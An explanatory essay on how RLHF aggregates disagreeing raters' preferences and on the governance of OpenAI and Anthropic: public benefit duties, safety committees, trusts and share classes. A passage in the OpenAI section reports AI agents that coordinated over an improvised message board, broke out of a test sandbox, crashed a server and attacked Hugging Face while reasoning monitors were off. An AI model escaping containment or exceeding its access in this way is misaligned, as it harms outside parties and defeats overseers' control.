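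Most training on ratings uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance that a rater prefers it is 73%. Training sets the rewards to make the collected ratings as probable as possible. This is sensible if each answer has one right score and raters sometimes make mistakes. If raters disagree because they want different things, the same calculation is a voting rule, because it combines their preferences into one ranking.

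Suppose a user asks whether AI companies should test new models for longer, and 100 raters compare three answers. The *cautious* answer argues for longer testing, the *bold* one argues for faster release, and the *balanced* one presents both arguments.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Cautious | Balanced | Bold |
| 45 | Balanced | Bold | Cautious |

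A majority prefers the cautious answer to both the balanced answer and the bold one. But the balanced answer wins 45% of its comparisons with the cautious one and all of its comparisons with the bold one, for an average of 72.5%. The cautious answer averages 55% and the bold one 22.5%. If every pair is compared equally often, training gives the bold answer a reward of 0, the cautious one about 0.99 and the balanced one about 1.52.

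| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | What the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced or cautious | 45% | 63% |
| Balanced or bold | 100% | 82% |
| Cautious or bold | 55% | 73% |

Every prediction is wrong, because no set of three rewards can fit all three percentages. The best fit does match each answer's average win rate. For instance, the predictions for the balanced answer, 63% and 82%, average 72.5%, which is its actual average. An answer that wins more often on average therefore always gets a higher reward, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. With three, two and one points as before, the balanced answer gets 245 points, the cautious one 210 and the bold one 145. The balanced answer, which most raters put second, therefore gets the highest reward.

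Halpern and colleagues trace this result back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The result is exact only when ratings are unlimited and each answer has its own freely adjustable reward. They point out that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate. A company may want that for a chatbot that talks to strangers about politics, but critics complain that the Borda count rewards blandness. Either way, the company has chosen whose preferences prevail, though it may think it has only fitted a statistical model.

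Further training can turn a small lead into a near certainty. The standard method multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the balanced and cautious answers were equally likely at first, the balanced one becomes 1.7 times as likely as the cautious one when β is 1, and about 200 times as likely when β is 10. With β at 10, the 55 raters who prefer the cautious answer would hardly ever see it.

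Developers often replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This can reverse the result, even though it looks like data cleaning. The cautious answer then wins both its comparisons and gets the highest reward. Ranking options by how many head-to-head votes they win is called the *Copeland rule*.

The result also depends on which answers raters see. Without the bold answer, the cautious one would win by 55 to 45. The bold answer therefore changes which of the other two comes first, even though it loses to both, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. Paraphrases can also change the winner without anyone changing their opinion. If the data include eight more versions of the balanced answer and raters are indifferent among all nine, each version wins only 54.5% of its comparisons on average, because most are against the other versions.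 The cautious answer still wins 55%, so it gets the highest reward.

Language models produce such near-copies all the time. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proved that this kind of training is vulnerable to them, and propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Their correction works once the developer has defined how to measure the similarity between two answers. Halpern and colleagues note that this definition is then the difficult part, since two answers can share nearly all their words and still make opposite recommendations.

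### When a reward overrides agreement

If training sets a separate reward for each answer, an answer that every rater prefers to another at least gets the higher reward. Real systems can't store a reward for every possible answer, so they calculate rewards from features of the text, using the same formula for all answers. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the answer every rater prefers can then fail to get the higher reward.

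*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example with only one rater. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its warmth, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The rater gives accuracy half as much weight as warmth.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Rater's score | Trained reward, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
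| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the reward puts B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the other answers mainly in accuracy. Training therefore puts nearly all the available weight on accuracy, and the narrow preference for C over B has too little influence to change this. The numbers are illustrative, and the limit on the weights is part of the example. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among several raters can have the same effect without an explicit limit, because it penalises large rewards on disputed comparisons.

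Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a wide range of training objectives, including the usual one, but it assumes that the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward formulas. It can fail with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the networks' parameters are suitably bounded.

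These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. For a polynomial of a given degree, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a set of answers large enough and awkwardly enough placed that the polynomial cannot fit it. Real raters are also seldom unanimous. The result is more worrying for Constitutional AI, where the "voters" can be a handful of principles. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward.

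Better data may help more than a better formula. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, rewards based on weighted sums respect unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. No real collection of ratings meets this condition, but a developer could get closer to it by choosing which pairs to show raters. Even in the ideal case, the reward can contradict a consistent majority.

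### How much welfare a rule can lose

Ratings also leave out how much people care, and *distortion* measures how much worse the outcome could be as a result. Suppose each rater's benefit from an answer is a number between 0 and 1, and call the average benefit welfare. A rule's distortion is the highest welfare any model could have achieved divided by the welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the ratings. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule loses no welfare.

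How bad the outcome gets depends on how consistently people choose. In the usual model, a rater who benefits by d more from A than from B picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−ηd)), where a higher η means less random choices. Suppose 60% of raters benefit only from A, by 0.1, and the other 40% benefit only from B, by 1. B is much better overall, with average welfare of 0.4 compared with 0.06 for A.

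If η is 10, people who slightly prefer A often pick B by chance, and B wins 56% of the comparisons. If η is 50, almost everyone picks the answer they prefer, so A wins 60% and the model is trained to give A, even though A provides less than a sixth of the welfare that B does. The random choices are useful because they show how little the people making them care.

Halpern and colleagues report that Paul Gölz and colleagues (2025) worked out bounds on the worst-case distortion when there are three or more answers. For large η, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². These bounds assume that all raters share the same η and that nothing holds the model close to its original behaviour. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves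 this limit, so its worst-case distortion is at most about half that of standard training.

Nash learning looks for a model whose answers raters would prefer, at least half the time, to those of any other model, without turning the ratings into a single reward. When majority preferences form a cycle, such a model has to vary its answers at random, but when one answer beats all the others, as the cautious one does in the example, the model always gives that answer. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, raters would still prefer its answers at least half the time to those of any model that moves no further.

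Asking raters better questions could help more than improving the rule for combining their answers. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out what kinds of raters there are and how many of each, but one is not. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

All these figures include only the raters' benefits. If an answer helps the person who asked but endangers someone else, distortion can be low while the harm is enormous. For example, an answer might be worth $1 to a user and add a one-in-a-billion chance of the $800 billion accident. Its expected harm is $800, but a rater comparing it with a refusal sees a useful answer and an unhelpful one.

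### Serving people who disagree

A company can train *several reward models* instead of one, each for a cluster of people with similar views. Halpern and three co-authors have a method that looks for a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the split among raters, without clustering people. *Personalisation* estimates a reward for each user, usually as a mixture of a few shared components. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites evidence that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate one person's mixture.

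Freedman uses such personal rewards as a jury. The model drafts several answers, each juror's reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The company can change the jurors or the rule without retraining the model, and outsiders can check how an answer won. As values change, the company can add jurors by asking new people a few questions. Freedman tested the idea only on simulated people from different centuries, and found that the choice of jurors and voting rule could change the outcome substantially. The company therefore still has to decide who counts, but the jury makes those decisions easier to see.

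*Mixed policies* let the model vary its answers. One version, *random dictatorship*, follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, so nobody has a reason to lie about their own. Under standard training, the 55 raters in the example could make the cautious answer win by pretending to like the balanced one least, but under random dictatorship a lie could only hurt the person who told it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a single model can reproduce the expected effects of random dictatorship if people's preferences are weighted sums of known features.

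| Method | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Standard reward training | Balanced |
| Training on the majority's choice for each pair | Cautious |
| Nash learning | Cautious |
| Random dictatorship | Cautious 55% of the time, balanced 45% |
| Personalisation | Cautious for 55 people, balanced for 45 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. This method has the same weakness as setting a risk limit before a majority vote, and it protects only people whose preferences the company has collected.

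A company can also look for common ground. The model might present several reasonable views side by side, or help a group draft a *consensus statement* that most of its members can accept. DeepMind's Habermas machine, an AI mediator, helps groups draft such statements. They suit questions on which people agree more than they realise. On other questions, the statement with the widest support may be vague.

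### Which disagreements these methods can settle

Personalisation can settle disagreements about tone. If one user likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, each can have what they want without making the other worse off. If a company held a vote on tone, it would create a needless conflict.

Personalisation can only partly settle disagreements about contested opinions. A user who wants a chatbot to argue for lower taxes can get that without preventing anyone else from hearing the opposite case. But people who hear only their own views may become harder to persuade, and the political effects reach everyone. Halpern and colleagues report calls for limits on personalisation for this reason. A company could let users choose the style and emphasis of an answer while giving everyone the same facts and a fair account of the main objections. The limits have to be the same for all users,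 so people can still disagree about what they should be.

None of these methods can settle whether to release a dangerous capability, because people who refuse it for themselves remain exposed to what others do with it. If the AI company offers restricted and unrestricted versions of its model, 95% of users might choose the restricted one. But if the 1% chance of an accident comes entirely from a few malicious users, and they all choose the unrestricted version, the chance is still 1%. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. If the company releases its model with a probability of 55% because 55% of people want it to, chance decides whether everyone is exposed to the same risk, including those who opposed the release.

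Shared dangers need rules that apply to everyone, such as Microsoft's ban on helping with cyberattacks. Stakeholders can help decide what these rules should forbid, but they need information about the harm to outsiders, which they can't get by comparing the model's answers. An assembly that had studied the risks could set λ, and the company could use it to decide which kinds of request the model must refuse.

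Even a well-chosen rule reduces the danger only as far as the model obeys it. If testers find that users can trick the model into breaking the rule one time in ten, the company's board still has to decide whether that is good enough for release.

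## Binding the company to the objective

Suppose an assembly has set λ at 0.7, experts have put the chance of an accident at 1%, and the AI company's board has promised to act on both figures. The company should then test its model. But waiting still costs $5 billion, and by the time the board decides, a rival may have announced a release or a large computing bill may have come due. The promise is worth little unless someone who doesn't face the same temptations can enforce it.

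Public statements alone barely bind a company. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 IPO, but the motto had no legal force, and Ortutay notes that critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further. Both have adopted a legal form that changes their directors' duties and have let someone other than investors choose most or all of those directors. OpenAI has also made commitments to two state attorneys general.

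### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set the weight of each. It seems to rule out a λ of 0, but it doesn't determine whether λ should be 0.1 or 0.9.

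The AI company's board could therefore defend either decision. It could justify releasing the model by pointing to the extra $5 billion for investors and earlier access for users, or justify testing it by pointing to the $8 billion of expected harm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Delaware courts review this balancing under the business judgment rule, so they don't second-guess decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest.

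People the company might injure can't sue to make the directors weigh their interests. They can seek damages after an accident, but only shareholders can sue over how the board balanced competing interests, and shareholders gain from early release. Such shareholder suits have been very rare.

Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubt that directors would use such freedom for anyone but shareholders. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites their 2020 article, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, for the point that investors appoint directors and often tie directors' pay to the share price. A duty to balance lets directors look after bystanders but gives them no personal reason to do it. Directors of ordinary corporations already have most of that permission, so some scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly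 redundant.

The public benefit form may matter more when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis imagined Twitter's directors having to accept Elon Musk's high offer, and says the public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. But Hart and Zingales's takeover model suggests a limit to this protection. A duty on directors doesn't bind shareholders, who may sell to a bidder because each believes their own sale won't affect the outcome. The bidder can then elect directors who weigh profit against the public benefit differently.

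Hart and Zingales therefore suggest stronger measures to founders who want a company to stay clean. The founders can write a ban on the harmful activity into the charter, keep shares with extra votes, or set up an entrenched board like a charity's. All three take power from ordinary shareholders, which is awkward given Hart and Zingales's argument that shareholders should vote more. Founders need these measures only if they don't trust future shareholders, and they must then decide whom to trust instead.

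### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that ran on donations. When it needed more capital, it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's control, limited investors' profits to at most a hundred times their investment, and advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

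In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, has tracked what has happened to those concessions.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake in the business that is worth close to $200 billion. It also holds a special class of stock that lets it alone appoint the business's directors and also lets it remove them. OpenAI calls this Class N stock, a name Anthropic uses for shares that generally have no vote. The business needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new stock that votes on directors. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice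 before it agrees to a change of mission or control.

On safety and security issues, the agreements allow directors of the business to consider only the mission, rather than balance it against stockholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require precautions, including halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board but may observe meetings of the business's board.

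The mission-only rule is stricter than any value of λ. Even a shareholder with a λ of 1 would release the AI company's model if the chance of an accident were 0.5%. Under the rule, directors may not count the $5 billion cost of waiting, so if money were the only reason for an early release, they would have to test the model even if the chance of an accident were one in a million.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, which involves more than avoiding accidents. A director could argue that an early release would help sick people, that its profits would pay for safety research, or that it would keep OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The rule against counting profit for the investors' sake would still let directors count it as a means to the mission. It would, however, bar them from openly preferring $5 billion for investors to the safety of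 strangers.

The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security decision. A release date, for example, involves both safety and sales. If the board treated it as a commercial matter, the ordinary duty to balance would apply and the committee might have no right to intervene. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it makes this distinction, and asks the company to publish the relevant contract.

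### Whether OpenAI has kept the agreements

The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said nobody resisted when the committee used its authority. The public doesn't know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever won a serious conflict with the business.

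OpenAI's hardest test so far was a security failure it disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble had started in May, when AI agents working on separate tasks began to communicate through an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

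Around 700 of some 1,200 agents then took part in the attack, carrying out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not been running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, but Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious.

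It rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The evidence for a breach is weak, since people who care only about the mission can still make bad decisions, and nobody has shown that money influenced these. The incident does show a different gap, because the rule binds directors, but employees decided whether to stop a test or restart a server. The safety committee could have intervened only if it knew about the problem, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings.

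Not For Private Gain checked all 20 concessions in September 2026.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The foundation can still appoint and remove directors, and the committee has delayed models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The foundation approves major changes, and directors who sit on both boards receive training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
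| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule, staff and resources for the foundation, and a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet decided | 3 | A public report on progress towards the mission, and a second director who serves only the foundation |

For most of the eight presumptions, the campaign had found no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. The attorneys general meet OpenAI's leaders and may know more, but the public has to take much of the arrangement on trust.

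The foundation's independence is easier to judge, because in September 2026 its board had the same members as the business's board, apart from Kolter. To block a plan they had approved for the business, directors would therefore have to vote against it on the foundation's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

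At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the business employs the safety researchers, which is true and sensible. But the agreements make the foundation responsible for checking their work, and that check isn't worth much if the business runs it.

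After the attack, OpenAI accepted that its safeguards needed to change. On 18 August it announced new ones, promised to update its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, and said it would slow some training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for this but objects to the order of events. OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached a critical level of capability, but it classed its model Astra as having critical cyber capabilities before it had written the safeguards for such a model.

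A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker ones, unless the law also sets a minimum. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under California's law if it breaks this framework, and it promises less in it than in the older document. In the older document, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators and to stopping further development at critical capability levels. The newer one says that OpenAI "may" seek outside evaluators' input and leaves out the commitment to stop development.

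### Guardians who do too much

The OpenAI Foundation's directors are what Fried and Reiter call *mission guardians*, people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Unlike ordinary directors, guardians don't answer to investors, who can't replace them. A company also can't easily pay guardians for success, as it can most managers. It can reward a manager for raising profit, which is measurable, but nobody can measure how much a decision benefited humanity in time to set a bonus.

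Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians might, but argue that with so much freedom they may also do too much, and may harm both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and say it has happened at two of the three companies they know of that had both such guardians and a sharp conflict between mission and profit.

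In 2000, the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker with progressive politics. As part of the deal, the two companies agreed to create a separate Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors, who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

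For about two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers responded with boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute reached courts in the United States and Israel. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

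The board didn't get what it wanted either. The directors had campaigned against selling the ice cream there because they considered the sales incompatible with the mission. But in 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to continue the sales permanently, and no future board could stop them. Unilever spun off its ice cream business into a separate company in 2025.

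Fried and Reiter give the same account of the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive, apparently at least partly because they thought the safety mission required it, and accepted the risk that investors would lose everything. One director later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

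All but one of the original directors then left the board, and their replacements came mostly from the top of government and the technology industry. Some of the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety also eventually left OpenAI and started companies that could compete with it. Fried and Reiter consider this a failure on two counts, because the directors had endangered the investors' money and ended up with less influence over safety than before.

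There are only two cases, and they aren't much alike. A dispute over ice cream sales in Israel is weak evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous AI model. Unilever's market value may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts, though that is no reason to reject the account.

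Both boards may have failed because they had too little power rather than too much. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the operations and could go around them. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay. If the boards had been able to make their decisions last, investors might have suffered more, but the mission, as the boards understood it, would have gained.

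Fried and Reiter think most companies with strong guardians and no such crises are too different from AI companies to be a good comparison. Bodies with a mission control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but they have no outside investors to overrule. The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but their controlling bodies have missions that fit well with making money. None of these companies faces the conflict of an AI company that is supposed to give up profit for safety.

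Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies can protect the public, because unguarded rivals will take the opportunities that guarded companies give up. The invented company shows roughly when this matters. Suppose its waiting has a probability q of causing a rival to release an equally dangerous model that the rival would otherwise have held back. Waiting then avoids only $8 billion × (1 − q) of expected harm. If the board counts harm to strangers in full and ignores the rival's profit, waiting is worth its $5 billion cost only if q is below 3/8. With a λ of 0.7, q has to be below about 11%.

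The objection is weaker if the rival would release its model at the same time anyway, because the invented company still prevents the accident that its own model might have caused. How long the opportunity lasts also matters, since customers may wait six months for a product but will go elsewhere if they can never buy it.

### Guardians who give way to profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expects guardians to fail in the opposite way. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to keep investors from pushing the company towards profit, but the paper argues that they overlooked "superstakeholders". These are employees, suppliers and others to whom the company has given a large stake in its future profits. Their interest is similar to that of investors, and they have more power.

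Traditional theories of corporate responsibility tend to treat employees as needing protection from shareholders. But an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares is also a shareholder, and is much harder to replace than most investors. A computing supplier can also be a part-owner and lender. Both can influence the company by threatening to withhold something it needs, without electing a director, suing or making a takeover bid.

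Roberto Tallarita made a related point about OpenAI soon after Altman's return. Because AI companies need such large investments, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", as Fried and Reiter quote him. Even if guardians refuse to count profit, they still need someone to pay for computing.

The November 2023 crisis fits this account at least as well as the other one. The guardians did act, but people with financial stakes in the business reversed their decision. Whatever the staff's motives, when guardians lose their seats after one confrontation, their successors learn to avoid another.

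The two accounts lead to different advice. Fried and Reiter think giving investors a way to dismiss the guardians would reduce the risk of double trouble, though they admit it would also make the guardians more likely to do too little. If superstakeholders are the main danger, the guardians are already too weak, and a company should instead pay its key people in ways that depend less heavily on the share price. That would be expensive, because rivals offer shares to the same researchers.

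Guardians might avoid both failures if they could act on a small scale. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's money at once, so guardians will either put it off for too long or cause a crisis when they try it. Delaying one model puts less money at risk, and fewer people will threaten to resign over it. If Kolter's testimony is accurate, OpenAI's safety committee has used such a power at least twice without a public fight. That record is more promising than the one from 2023, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how much profit was at stake.

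### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic deliberately chose who would oversee it, while OpenAI inherited its overseers from its days as a nonprofit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust received a special class of stock, Class T, that gave it the right to elect an increasing number of directors over time.

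Anthropic added a second centre of power when it went public in November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked existing shareholders to approve special shares for its founders. Anthropic now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One vote per share, and together 49.9% of general votes |
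| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The founders' voting power is separate from the trust's power to elect directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that shareholders elect three of the seven directors in general votes, and the founders hold enough votes to decide those elections alone. The trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs an additional approval.

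Public shareholders can vote, but their votes hardly ever change the result. The flotation sold 1.127 billion Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026), and the company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders can decide a vote, however, if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, because those votes then follow the split among the Class A holders.

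An index fund that convened an investor assembly could use this exception, but it would otherwise have to rely on persuasion. Its investors also could not count on a takeover to change the company, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders' share is thus an equally strong defence against the kind of bid that causes amoral drift and against shareholders who want more caution than the founders do.

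New stock can't dilute the founders' share. That share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days. The founders can keep their control even if they sell or give away nearly all their other stock, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the flotation price of $83, which appears to be somewhat over 1% of the company.

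Small holdings reduce the founders' financial reason to take risks with other people's safety. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a shareholder with 1.4% of the invented company would vote to test its model if their λ was above about 0.02. The pledge to give most of the money away might lower the threshold further, or it might do nothing, because a founder who expects to spend the money on good causes could want as much of it as possible.

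Investors don't necessarily lose by giving founders control. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that, since 1980, shares of technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. But founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes, so their control may not have caused the success.

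### What the trust can do

The trust exercises its power almost entirely by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the share-offering document, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, and before the IPO the company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But the trust cannot halt a release, as the OpenAI committee can. If the directors approved a release that the trustees thought reckless, the trustees would have to replace them, which is slow and drastic.

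The directors the trust elects also have a looser duty than OpenAI's directors. They only have to balance the mission against other interests, so a director may conclude in good conscience that $5 billion of profit justifies a 1% risk.

The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong written before the flotation, described a board on which the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by common shareholders, and one director elected by preferred investors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The fourth trust-appointed director had resigned in May, so for about five months the trust's directors could not outvote the others without another director's support. The additional approval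 required for one seat therefore matters, because whoever can withhold it can keep the trust at three directors.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. There were four trustees in November 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

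*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the concern that trustees with such short terms may not feel responsible for the company the way an owner would. Research on foundation-controlled companies suggests that they do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners". The unlimited renewals may help, since a trustee who expects to stay for ten years has more reason to learn the business.

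It is also unclear who would correct a trustee who did nothing. Anthropic's lawyers say the company can sue the trustees, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Users and members of the public have no equivalent right. The company and its stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money by being too cautious, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but dangerous release.

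### Who can overrule the trust

Investors could at one time end the trust's power altogether. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, describe a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees, although Anthropic hadn't published all the details. They think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. Trustees who know that investors can remove them have a reason to avoid decisions that would anger most investors.

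The switch was not in the company's charter. In October 2026, loops found that the charter let the trust's stock become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, and presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in a separate agreement that Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as also letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

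This doesn't settle whether outside investors kept their power to remove the trust after the flotation. If they did, and if that power depends on general votes, they can no longer use it without the founders' agreement, because all the Class A shares together hold less than half of those votes. An investor who bought the shares believing that shareholders could remove an overcautious trust would be relying on the founders to want it removed too.

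Employees may therefore decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, at least on the limited matters their shares cover. They know the technology and would probably notice if either side misrepresented the risks. But many also own stock in the company, and the Class E shares that let them vote carry no profit to offset that interest. Under the account in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the employees' vote would give superstakeholders a formal say in addition to their power to resign.

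Suppliers have a subtler kind of influence. After the flotation, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, almost all of it in non-voting stock. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the public sale, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay its rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. Zinner explains that contracts let suppliers attach conditions to financing and act if rent goes unpaid, but that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

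The contracts may influence decisions even if nobody makes a threat. Anthropic has committed to pay about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year from 30 September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and the private sale, so it can accept delays for a while. Once it depends on revenue to pay these bills, a six-month delay to a model will be harder to accept, and a trustee who demanded one would have to explain where the money should come from.

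For now, the founders' views matter more than anyone else's in most disputes. They can choose caution, as Amodei did by delaying training in November, and later change their minds. The trust can outvote them on the board if it fills all four seats with people willing to oppose them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the directors it has chosen would do so.

### Who wins a conflict over the release

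Suppose the invented company's managers want to release the AI model now, and everyone else keeps the λ they had in the earlier vote. If the company is a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, the financial investors hold 60% of the votes and have a λ of 0.2. Under the 2017 model, they elect directors who will release the AI model and can easily defend this as a fair balance. With OpenAI's structure, the foundation's safety committee could stop the release if somebody told it about the 1% risk in time. With Anthropic's structure, the founders, whose λ is 0.8, would favour testing, but the outcome would be less certain if they wanted to release and only the trust objected.

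| | Public benefit corporation with ordinary shares | Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | Shareholders | The independent directors chose their own successors | The foundation | The trust elects four, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who can remove them | Shareholders | Unilever's investors could not remove the independent directors | The foundation | The trust can remove its own directors, but founders and employees together may be able to overrule it |
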